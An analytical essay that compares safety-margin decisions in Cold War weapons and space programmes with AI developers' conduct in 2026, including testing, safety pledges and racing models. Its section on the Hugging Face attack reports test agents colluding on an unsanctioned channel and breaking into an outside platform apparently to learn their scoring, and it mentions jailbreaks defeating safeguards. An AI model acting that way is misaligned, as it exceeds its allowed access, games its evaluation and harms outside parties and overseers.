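Coded locks called *permissive action links* moved control back towards the president, because no one could detonate a locked weapon until a senior authority released the code. In 1960 members of Congress and a Los Alamos scientist visited European bases and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, with only a few American guards nearby. President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in 1962. SAC resisted them on its own weapons for years because it feared that a lost or delayed code could stop a retaliatory attack. Kennedy and SAC faced the same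 rivalry but disagreed about whether unauthorized use or a failure to retaliate was the greater danger.

### The case for alert forces

Supporters of airborne alert argued that it made war less likely. A Soviet leader who knew that some bombers would survive had less reason to attack first. An American president could also wait longer before responding to a warning, because he would not lose the whole force if the warning was real. On this view, the flights gave leaders more time to avoid an accidental nuclear war but increased the chance of smaller accidents.

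Nobody can say whether the flights prevented a nuclear war. Khrushchev's respectful comment about them suggests that he noticed them, but before 1962 the Soviet Union had too few missiles to destroy the American force, even with no bombers in the air. The National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021) describes an "almost reflexive" American reliance on military displays during crises, which could frighten a rival as well as deter it.

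The argument was strongest before the United States had other forces that could survive an attack. By the late 1960s it had about a thousand Minuteman missiles in underground silos and dozens of Polaris submarines. After Palomares, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted to end the flights, but military leaders objected, and SAC cut them to about four a day. The Thule crash ended them two years later.

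The timing of the flights fits poorly with the idea that leaders take more risk as their lead shrinks. SAC started them when the Soviet Union had almost no intercontinental missiles and stopped them when it had hundreds. The false belief in a missile gap explains the start much better than the real balance of forces does, but it cannot explain why the flights continued for more than six years after officials knew there was no gap. One reason was caution about a surprise attack. Another was that SAC had built its routines around the flights and did not want to give them up.

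### What the Soviet Union did

The Soviet Union kept no fleet of armed bombers in the air comparable to the American airborne alert, and for much of the 1960s it stored many of its warheads apart from their missiles. Soviet leaders had political reasons to keep warheads away from their own officers, but separate storage also reduced the risk of an accidental launch. Although it trailed the United States, the Soviet Union may well have been more careful in the daily handling of its weapons.

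In 1962, however, Khrushchev took a much larger risk by secretly sending nuclear missiles to Cuba. He was far behind in intercontinental missiles but had reliable medium-range ones, which could reach much of the United States from the island. Stafford and colleagues' model predicts a similar gamble from a hostile laggard whose hardware might work. The missile balance was only part of his motive, however, because he also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion.

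*Are you really in a race?* suggests that American officials made this gamble more likely. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, publicly revealed that the United States was well ahead, which humiliated Khrushchev and meant he could no longer benefit from his bluff. Nine days later the Soviet Union tested a bomb of at least 50 megatons. The essay presents the test as a response to the speech, but Khrushchev had announced the test before Gilpatric spoke.

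The Cuban crisis frightened both governments. In 1963 they set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. Los Alamos credits the public outcry over Bravo with helping bring about the treaty.

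## What the cases share and where they differ

The seven cases contain 23 decisions in which people fairly clearly cut or kept a safety margin. Adding or restoring a margin counts as keeping it. The table leaves out choices about which weapons to have, such as Truman's hydrogen bomb decision and Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba. It also leaves out the copied Soviet atomic bomb, because the safer design was the quicker one to build. Brackets show a side's perceived position where it differed from its actual one.

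| Decision | Position | Margin | Date pressure | Secret? | Who could say no | Accident | Rival's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayak fuel recovery, 1949 (USSR) | Behind | Cut: workers sorted hot fuel by hand | First bomb | Yes | Nobody below Beria | Radiation sickness | Unaware |
| Techa discharges, 1949–51 (USSR) | Behind | Cut: no waste storage | Demands for output | Yes | Nobody outside the project | Poisoned river | Unaware |
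| K-19, 1958–61 (USSR) | Behind | Probably cut: no backup cooling | Unclear | Yes | Officers, who kept quiet | 8 dead | None known |
| R-16, 1960 (USSR) | Behind | Cut: pad not cleared, tanks not drained | 7 November anniversary | Yes | Only Nedelin | About 100 dead | Unaware |
| Extra Redstone test, 1961 (US) | Behind, narrowly | Kept | Soviet crewed flight | No | Von Braun's centre | None | None known |
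| Warheads stored apart, 1960s (USSR) | Behind | Kept | None | Yes | Party leaders | None known | None known |
| Soyuz 1, 1967 (USSR) | Behind | Cut: no successful test flight | May Day, Party meeting | Yes | State Commission | 1 dead | None known |
| Further uncrewed Soyuz flights, 1967–68 (USSR) | Behind | Kept | Moon race | Partly | Ustinov | None | None known |
| Uncrewed Zond flights, 1968 (USSR) | Behind | Kept | Apollo 8 | Partly | Mishin and senior officials | Crash, nobody aboard | Little effect |
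| N1, 1969 (USSR) | Behind | Cut: no full ground firing | Apollo 11 | Yes | Site commander, who gave way | Pad destroyed | None known |
| Wartime Hanford, 1944–45 (US) | Ahead | Cut: iodine released | War | Yes | Groves | Contaminated land | None |
| Hanford clean-up, 1946–49 (US) | Ahead | Kept | None | Yes | Atomic Energy Commission | None | None known |
| Green Run, 1949 (US) | Ahead, lead shrinking | Cut: filters off | None | Yes | Plant's safety staff | Contaminated land | None known |
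| Castle Bravo, 1954 (US) | Ahead (behind in usable bombs) | Cut: no evacuation | Emergency weapons programme | Partly | Task force | Fallout on islanders and fishermen | Joint test ban, 1963 |
| Airborne alert, 1958–68 (US) | Ahead (behind in missiles) | Cut: armed bombers in the air | None | Partly | President | Crashes | Not copied |
| Test flights before Gagarin, 1961 (USSR) | Ahead, narrowly | Kept | Mercury | Partly | State Commission | None | None known |
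| Coded locks, from 1962 (US) | Ahead | Kept | None | Partly | President | None | None known |
| *Thresher*, 1962–63 (US) | Ahead | Cut: joints untested | Late overhaul | Partly | Bureau of Ships, not told | 129 dead | None known |
| SUBSAFE, 1963 (US) | Ahead | Kept | None | No | Separate safety offices | No certified boat lost | None known |
| Voskhod, 1964–65 (USSR) | Ahead (about to be overtaken) | Cut: no escape at launch | Gemini | Yes | Korolev and officials | None | Not copied |
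| Apollo 1, 1967 (US) | Ahead | Cut: pure oxygen, slow hatch | End of the decade | No | NASA's managers | 3 dead | Hope of catching up |
| *Scorpion*, 1967 (US) | Ahead | Cut: work postponed | None fixed | Partly | Navy leaders | 99 dead, cause unknown | None known |
| Apollo 8, 1968 (US) | Ahead | Cut: no new test flight, no lander | End of the decade | At first | Webb, then Paine | None | Gave up racing to fly a crew around the Moon |

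### Behind or ahead

Trailing sides cut a safety margin in six of their ten decisions, and leading sides in nine of their 13. But Bravo's planners and the Strategic Air Command thought they were behind in some respect, and Korolev's bureau expected Gemini to overtake it. If these three decisions count as trailing, the figures become nine of 13 for trailing sides and six of ten for leading sides.

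These figures are not a rate, because the cases were chosen to include examples of restraint and probably still miss many hurried projects that ended well. Reclassifying a single decision changes the trailing side's share by several percentage points, and counting Voskhod's two flights separately would add another safety cut. The decisions also overlap, because Ustinov, Mishin and von Braun each took part in more than one.

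Comparing the same organisations before and after they changed places is more informative. American space managers cut margins more after 1965, the opposite of what the claim about laggards predicts. They added a Redstone test while trailing, then put crews into pure oxygen and onto Apollo 8 while leading. The Soviet record shows no clear change in either direction. Soviet managers kept a margin before Gagarin's flight and cut one for Voskhod while they led. After they fell behind, they cut margins for Soyuz 1 and the N1 but kept them for the later Soyuz and Zond flights.

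### Soviet or trailing?

Nine of the ten trailing decisions were Soviet and 11 of the 13 leading ones were American, so any difference between trailing and leading sides could be a difference between the two countries. In the table, Soviet officials cut margins in seven of 11 decisions and American officials in eight of 12, so neither country stands out. But these counts don't measure severity. Mayak's managers exposed thousands of people to radiation and told them little, while Apollo 8 put three volunteers at risk and hurt nobody.

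The Soviet Union was behind and the United States ahead in all but three of the decisions. The United States was careful while trailing when it ran an extra Redstone test. The Soviet Union, while leading, was careful in making test flights before Gagarin's but careless with Voskhod. This is mild evidence that trailing alone does not explain carelessness, but three decisions are too few to separate the effect of trailing from that of the Soviet system. Separating them would require a long American programme that stayed behind or a long Soviet one that stayed ahead.

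### Whose deadline?

Competition with a rival determined the date in eight of the decisions. Managers cut safety margins in four of these (the Mayak fuel recovery, Bravo, Voskhod and the N1) and kept the margins in the other four (the Redstone test, the flights before Gagarin, the later Soyuz flights and Zond). In five more decisions (the R-16, Soyuz 1, Apollo 1, Apollo 8 and the *Thresher*), a promise, a holiday or a late schedule at home determined the date, and managers cut margins in all five.

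This is surprising, because missing such a date usually harms a country less than losing to its rival. Nedelin could have waited until December to launch with little military effect. One possible reason is that missing a promised date is an immediate, personal failure for an official, while a whole country shares the blame for coming second. But the pattern could also be a selection effect, since historians have little reason to study anniversaries that passed without a rushed launch. Khrushchev's refusal to let Gagarin fly on May Day shows that a holiday can also make leaders cautious.

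Kennedy's promise belongs partly in both groups, because the rivalry led him to set a deadline that kept reducing safety after the United States had taken the lead.

### Who could stop the work

In every case in the table where a safety margin was kept, somebody had the power to insist on it. This is partly circular, because we learn that a person had that power when he uses it. Rules that already existed are better evidence. In 1961 Gilruth's group already had a rule that nobody would fly until every responsible party was satisfied, and von Braun used it to get his test. At Tyuratam in 1960, the officers responsible for clearing the pad served under the man who was breaking the rule.

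Authority did not help when the people who had it lacked information. The Bureau of Ships could have kept the *Thresher* in port, but the shipyard did not tell it that testing had stopped. Secrecy could also hide warnings, even at NASA, which was more open than the Soviet space programme. In 1966, before the Apollo 1 fire, an electrical fire broke out in a test rig for the spacecraft's air system, in pure oxygen at about a third of the pressure used in the fatal rehearsal. According to Barth, Lilley and colleagues (2020), in *Recurring Causes of Human Spaceflight Mishaps during Flight Tests and Early Operations*, the incident report was classified, so staff without a security clearance could not read it.

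Some officials had the authority to stop work and information about the risks, and still went ahead. Webb approved Apollo 8 despite his doubts, and Ustinov, who slowed Soyuz in 1968, had reportedly hurried it a year earlier. A person who can stop work protects a crew only if he expects to suffer more from an accident than from a delay.

### The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak

If a rival is the main reason for thin safety margins, the margins should recover when the rival leaves the race. The Soviet biological weapons programme offers a rough test. The United States announced the end of its offensive programme on 25 November 1969 and destroyed its stocks in 1971–1972, according to Leitenberg's testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). Both countries signed a treaty banning such weapons in April 1972. In 1975 the Soviet government declared that it had no biological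 weapons, according to the University of Maryland security research centre CISSM (2013).

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people in the Urals. Anthrax is a bacterial disease that usually affects livestock, and people who inhale the spores often die. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. They burned uninspected meat at checkpoints and put up posters warning people not to eat it. They later reported 96 cases and 64 deaths. The KGB confiscated the hospital records.

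Two Soviet doctors presented the story that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak in the United States in 1988, and some of the scientists who later disproved it found it plausible. Those scientists reached Sverdlovsk in 1992 and pieced together the outbreak from a compensation list, gravestones, autopsy notes and interviews with families. They identified 77 patients, of whom 66 died (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*).

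Meselson and colleagues then mapped where people had been in the daytime during the first week of April. Of the 66 patients they could place, 60 had been in a narrow strip about 4 km long that began at Compound 19 and ran south. Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 km away. Five victims lived and worked elsewhere in the city but had attended army classes next to the laboratory, starting on 2 April. The first person fell ill on 4 April, and between those dates the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April. The team estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped.

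The study could not establish why the spores escaped. The usual explanation comes from Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official in the civilian branch of the programme, who told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. His account is plausible but probably second-hand, since Compound 19 belonged to the military. He also said that hundreds of thousands could have died if the wind had blown towards the city, which seems far too high. At a ceramics factory nearly 3 km downwind, 1 to 2% of the workers fell ill. If everyone in Sverdlovsk had received the same dose as those workers, there would have been 12,000 to 24,000 cases, and the plume was too narrow to reach everyone.

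If Alibekov is right about the filter, replacing it would have prevented the outbreak, and nothing in his account suggests that a deadline was to blame. The programme had no active American competitor by then, though Soviet officials may not have believed that. When the Americans invited Soviet ministers to see their converted weapons plants, the response was "dismissive, disdainful", according to CISSM. American intelligence had also run a deception campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied the United States had a secret programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes a book that calls this "a horrendous mistake" and suggests that it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief.

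So the Soviets may have believed they were still in a race after their rival had left it. The evidence for this belief comes largely from former scientists, because the Soviet records remain closed. There are also signs that the programme was not driven by the race alone. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Soviet leaders seem to have been conflicted about how and when to use the weapons, which would be odd if the programme had existed only to match an enemy. According to History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010), Soviet leaders were still debating in the last years of the Cold War how to handle the cover-up.

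Sverdlovsk shows that a rival's departure does not make a dangerous programme safe, but not whether the Soviet system or a mistaken belief in an American programme mattered more. The deaths were private harm, since all the known victims were in the Soviet Union and anthrax does not normally spread between people. A leak of a contagious germ could have caused shared harm.

### Accidents that need no rival

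Several theories of accidents don't involve competition. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually fail however careful their operators are, because their parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw and a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The loss of the *Thresher* fits this theory well if the court of inquiry was right that several systems failed within minutes of one another.

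Most of the other accidents fit the theory of complex systems badly. The danger of sitting beside a fuelled missile, for example, was obvious. Critics also object that complexity is hard to measure before an accident reveals it. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins pointed out that even Three Mile Island followed warnings that managers had ignored. Another group of researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control and found that some organisations run hazardous systems with very few accidents. They credited training, backups and a willingness to let junior staff stop work. Rickover's reactor programme had some of the same features.

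Scott Sagan compared these two schools of thought using the safety record of nuclear weapons. He expected the evidence to favour the optimists, because no weapon had exploded by accident, but the near-accidents he found persuaded him that Perrow was closer to the truth. La Porte replied that his group had described a few unusual organisations and had never claimed that good management could eliminate accidents. Sagan's evidence is of little use for estimating how close any single incident came to disaster.

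In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan used interviews and NASA's records to study the shuttle that broke up in 1986. She found that engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, and that each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. She called this process the *normalisation of deviance*. She rejected the idea that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. Perrow thought she gave too much weight to culture and too little to managers' power.

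Vaughan's explanation fits the Apollo 1 fire and the *Thresher* better than Perrow's does, because past successes had reassured managers in both cases. The N1's managers, by contrast, hurried after a failure. Vaughan's explanation also suggests why a leader might become careless, since a leader usually has more past successes, but none of these theorists set out to test that idea.

Barth and colleagues broke down eight spaceflight mishaps between 1967 and 2014, including Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1, into 180 causes. Weak technical checks or risk management contributed to all eight, incomplete procedures to seven, and poor control of schedules to five. At least two of the five had nothing to do with the Moon race. In 1981, nitrogen in a space shuttle compartment killed three technicians after managers, to save time, had allowed other jobs to run alongside hazardous work. Before a private spaceplane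 broke up in 2014, American regulators had been under pressure to finish reviewing its permit application within 120 days.

The study shares some weaknesses with the table above. Its eight mishaps are too few for firm statistics, and it has no comparison group of programmes that avoided accidents. The number of causes also depends on how thoroughly investigators looked. Apollo 1 has 34 causes, while a near-disaster on the first shuttle launch has eight, partly because the engineers who investigated the launch did not examine the organisation. The study also accepts the disputed explanation that a factory process damaged Soyuz 1's parachute container. As a check, a separate researcher sorted 513 recommendations by NASA's safety panel from 1972 to 2012. Five of the most common categories, including schedules, matched those in the study. This suggests that schedule problems are common even without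 a superpower rival, though it does not show that a rival makes no difference.

An older study of shuttle accidents in 1981 and 1982, quoted by Barth and colleagues, attributed time pressure more to "inadequate scheduling and coordination" than to the overall schedule. If that holds more widely, some of the harm that people blame on races comes from planning that would have been poor even at a slower pace.

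### How the models' predictions did

Models of private harm usually assume that whoever takes the risk also suffers the harm. In *To regulate or not* (2019), for instance, a developer that skips safety half the time bears half the risk of disaster. In the Cold War, harm could be confined to the country that took the risk without falling on the officials who chose to take it. Beria, for example, did not sort fuel, and the shipyard's managers were not aboard the *Thresher*. Officials who are not exposed to the harm themselves will accept more danger than these models predict, whether their country is ahead or behind.

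**Stafford and colleagues predict that a laggard gambles if its hardware might win and otherwise waits.** The evidence is mixed. Where the harm was private, the Soviet decision to keep Zond uncrewed fits the prediction, but Soyuz 1 carried a man after three uncrewed attempts had failed, and NASA waited even though its rocket might have beaten Gagarin to space. Where the harm was shared, Khrushchev's missiles in Cuba fit the prediction well. Storing warheads apart from their missiles does not, because a hostile laggard with working weapons handled them cautiously. The cases hardly test whether a laggard becomes careful again once it has caught up.

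**The cases mostly do not support the claim that margins are thinnest when a race is close and both sides know it.** Emery-Xu and colleagues use the space race as their example, and Voskhod supports them. But both sides were careful in early 1961, when the crewed race was closest, and NASA took its risks with Apollo 8 when it had a comfortable lead. Among the cases of shared harm, the timing of airborne alert does not fit the claim either.

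**A side takes risks when it thinks its own programme is weak.** This prediction comes from the version of the model in which each team knows only its own capability. It fits the cases of shared harm best, because the false missile gap helps explain why airborne alert began, though not why it lasted. In the cases of private harm, overconfidence was often the problem, whereas competitors in the models know how much danger they are accepting.

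Emery-Xu and colleagues also predict that safety will fall as it becomes clearer how to win. Their example is the first atomic bomb. In 1939–1940, estimates of the uranium-235 it would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published their results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and secrecy and spending grew. This is weak support, because open publication is not a safety margin, and physicists began that same year to study whether a bomb could ignite the air. Mayak is a better example, because its leaders had a proven design and knew that plutonium was what they lacked.

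**No decision in the table shows a government taking more risk after it saw its rival take one.** Such responses were the strongest pattern in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, who explain them with a model in which some players copy their rival's last move. Secrecy is one reason the cases differ, but the Soviet Union did not copy airborne alert even though Khrushchev knew about it. Governments did respond to each other's achievements, but this supports only a much weaker version of the claim that leaders copy laggards.

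**A leader slows down when the shared danger is large enough.** Truman did not slow down, although his advisers recommended it. The 1963 test ban fits this pattern better, and it covered explosions that each side could detect from a distance. Biological weapons illustrate the difficulty Fudenberg and Koh describe when a competitor hides its progress. The United States stopped its program, while the Soviet Union continued in secret for at least ten years. However, the American decision differed somewhat from the strategy in their model because it did not depend on Soviet restraint.

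**Margins stay thin without a rival close by.** The *Thresher*, Apollo 1, Sverdlovsk and the later shuttle accidents all fit this prediction, as does the long use of airborne alert, where the harm could have been shared. But the prediction is hard to contradict, because nearly every organisation has deadlines, budgets and bad habits. It also doesn't explain the Mayak fuel recovery, Voskhod's three-man crew or the haste to launch a second N1 before Apollo 11, where the rival's progress was the main reason for hurrying.

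## Whether AI developers that are behind take less care

In the Cold War cases, the trailing side was nearly always Soviet. AI companies allow a slightly fairer comparison because several of them work in the same country, under the same laws, and hire from the same pool of researchers, but some are behind others.

### Who is ahead

In late 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had the strongest publicly available models. In November the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first. Meta and xAI, also American, were behind these three companies. The best Chinese models were some months behind the American ones, though Chinese developers led in *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run.

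Developers' real ranking may differ from the one their public models suggest, because they keep some models to themselves. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. Rivals can only guess how good these models are, so each company acts on where it thinks it stands, much as Korolev did before Sputnik.

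The American government believes that the United States leads in AI. *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, refers to "our global AI dominance" and calls for rapidly deploying the best and most secure technology.

### Safety reports, testing time and grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from new technologies, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade developers. In the latest edition, from summer 2026, seven experts graded nine companies. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Anthropic came first and led in five of the six areas. The industry as a whole did badly, and *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (AFP, 2026) highlights its failure to deal with "existential" threats, those that could end humanity or ruin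 its future.

The previous edition, from December 2025, graded Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind clearly above xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, though even the best grade was only a C+. The companies with the strongest models had the best safety grades, as we would expect if trailing developers take less care.

The record on individual releases is more mixed. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report and published one about six weeks later. But in March Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing a first safety report on it, and in April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying the model was not at the frontier.

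Leading developers also cut testing time. OpenAI was one of the leaders in 2025, when the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that the company now gave its staff and outside groups days to test a new model, rather than the months they once had. People familiar with the tests blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Automated tests can check more in a day, so shorter testing is not always worse.

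The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests models, has made a more direct comparison. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common *jailbreak*, a prompt written to get around safeguards. The American models it tested complied with 8%. The agency had a motive to make Chinese models look bad, but the choice of test alone can't easily explain such a large gap.

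Chinese developers do face safety checks, however. Since 2023, China has required a security assessment before a company offers many kinds of generative AI to the public, whereas American federal testing is voluntary. The Chinese assessment focuses heavily on political content, so a model can pass it and still help a criminal.

### What published measures miss

Grades and reports mostly measure what a company discloses. A developer could test carefully without publishing much, or ignore an excellent policy it had published. The US Navy ordered ultrasonic tests of the *Thresher*'s joints, but the shipyard stopped testing, and an assessor who read only the order would not have known.

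An overall grade also combines different kinds of conduct. Krishan notes that the panel that ranked Anthropic first also criticised the company's "questionable military engagements", which have little to do with whether it tests its models properly.

The correlation between capability and good grades may have other causes. Leading companies can afford more safety staff and attract more scrutiny. Money cannot be the whole explanation, because Meta is one of the richest companies in the world and still had a low grade. A company's culture probably matters too. Anthropic already had the best grade in the first edition of the index, in December 2024, when it was far behind OpenAI in users and revenue, so its later rise cannot explain why it scores well.

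Rankings can also hide a general decline, because the order can stay the same when every company lowers its standards. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) describes an outside review which found that the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Companies with equal standards can also pose different levels of danger, because a more capable model can do more harm when its safeguards fail.

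### How leaders respond to rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities. The new version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to keep its own safeguards more protective. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar clause for cases where a rival's system posed a serious risk.

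These clauses resemble the behavior described in the claim that leaders copy laggards, and what players in the laboratory race tended to do after a rival's unsafe move. The companies can argue that refusing to give criminals dangerous help protects few people if they can already get it from a rival's model. But this argument does not apply to every risk, because a rival's carelessness does not make a company's own model less likely to escape its control.

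Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In 2023 it had promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME (*Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026) that stopping alone would help nobody if competitors carried on. The company argued that in that case the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

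According to TIME, Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders thought both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The policy follows the same logic as Aschenbrenner's case for a comfortable lead. Much depends on how Anthropic judges its own position, since a company that always thinks a rival is close behind would never have to delay.

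Anthropic's decision is better evidence for the second claim than anything in the Cold War cases, because a leading developer openly gave up a safety commitment and cited its competitors as the reason. But Anthropic was responding to the fact that others would keep going, not to a particular unsafe release by a developer that was behind. It also dropped a promise, which is different from skipping a test. In November 2026, more than 1,000 critics signed a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it.

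The American government faced a similar choice. Newsday (2026) reports that President Trump postponed signing an order on AI oversight because he feared that such a policy could weaken the country's technological lead. The order he signed less than two weeks later, on 2 June, set up a voluntary system in which federal agencies can examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days.

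Fear of losing a lead may therefore have shortened this safety margin, but the order still added a check. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) interprets it as a turn towards caution by an administration that had at first left companies fairly free to act as they chose. Outsiders could not easily judge how strict the check was. In September 2026, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the government to give Congress and the public its framework for reviewing models.

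### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known failure of this period happened at a leading company. In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with AI agents, models that can carry out long tasks on their own. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported that August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

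The missing safety margin was isolation. If OpenAI had really cut the agents off from one another and from outside systems, the agents could not have organised the attack or reached their target. The isolation failed during a test, when a developer is supposed to be looking for dangerous behaviour.

The reason the margin was so thin is less clear. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the case resembles the *Thresher*, whose builders had also received warnings. But this would not show that the executives acted out of fear of a rival. Managers at Apollo and Portsmouth had ignored warnings because earlier successes made them confident.

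OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued the company in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Unlike the Apollo 1 fire, the break-in harmed an outside party, another company that had not taken part in the test.

Rivals also learned of the attack within weeks, whereas the Soviet Union hid the R-16 explosion from most of the world for decades. In their next public moves, the leading companies accepted more oversight. The attack may have encouraged this, but the companies also faced lawsuits, public alarm and pressure from the US government.

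### Outside assessors and models held back

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

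These assessors can see much more than someone who reads a company's published reports, and they may notice when it stops following its own policy. Their reported powers concern access and publication, so they can embarrass a company but cannot stop a release. Under SUBSAFE, by contrast, a submarine's programme manager cannot overrule the offices that certify its safety. Both announcements came from leading developers, which widens the gap in disclosure between them and those that are behind.

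Leading developers have also held models back. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking. In June it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic used this short delay to let defenders secure their software.

Some of the restraint came from the US government. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, report that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the government had asked for time to assess it. OpenAI then launched the model publicly on 9 July. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their hacking abilities.

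Axios reported that by November many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. These statements are weaker evidence than an actual delay.

A model can still be dangerous if its release is held back, because the company can keep using it internally, for instance to build the next model. The Hugging Face attack began during a company's own test. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

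### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Singh 2026, *Trump, tech executives sign ‘morally binding’ AI document*, Reuters). The signatories therefore included both leading and trailing American developers.

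The accord runs to a single page and is voluntary. Gan, who analysed the White House text, lists the four layers of control that it asks each company to set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks them from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the results.

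The text sets no penalties, does not require companies to publish the results and does not address how fast they may develop AI. It suggests that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Basu reports disagreement about how much this achieved. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Londono (2026) welcomes it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a step towards self-regulation but sees unanswered questions.

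A separate government body, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting in October. It commissioned a report on AI risks and began work on a system for reporting incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Incident reporting could do more than the accord to expose problems at companies that publish little.

No Chinese company signed the accord. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump turned down these calls despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, the Chinese president. The accord could ease the pressure American companies put on each other to skimp on audits, but each can still cite China as a reason to hurry.

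### How much does racing add to speed?

Gan's model of an 18-month race between three equal laboratories suggests why safety audits alone might not slow them. The modeled race starts with AI that automates the engineering of new AI models and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Each laboratory uses half of its computing power to make its AI more capable and 5% for safety, and customers use the rest.

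The model then works out when a laboratory would accept another month of delay. The benefit of waiting is that safety research catches up, which reduces the danger. Gan measures danger as *cumulative hazard*, the monthly rates of risk added together, and a point here means one hundredth of that total. Companies bound by a common rule would accept an extra month if it cut the hazard by at least 0.25 points. A racing laboratory would want a cut of about 8.3 points, 33 times as much. This figure has three parts:

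- 0.25 points because profits are worth less if they come later;
- 0.5 points because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds;
- 7.5 points because arriving first improves its chance of winning the commercial prize.

| Scenario | Share of computing for capability | Length | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
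| Three laboratories, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four laboratories racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Racing therefore makes development nearly four times as fast as it would be under a common rule. The share of the added danger that comes from the prize for speed depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule, but removing it closes only 39% if each laboratory already counts all the danger it causes. The average of the two orders is 65%, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

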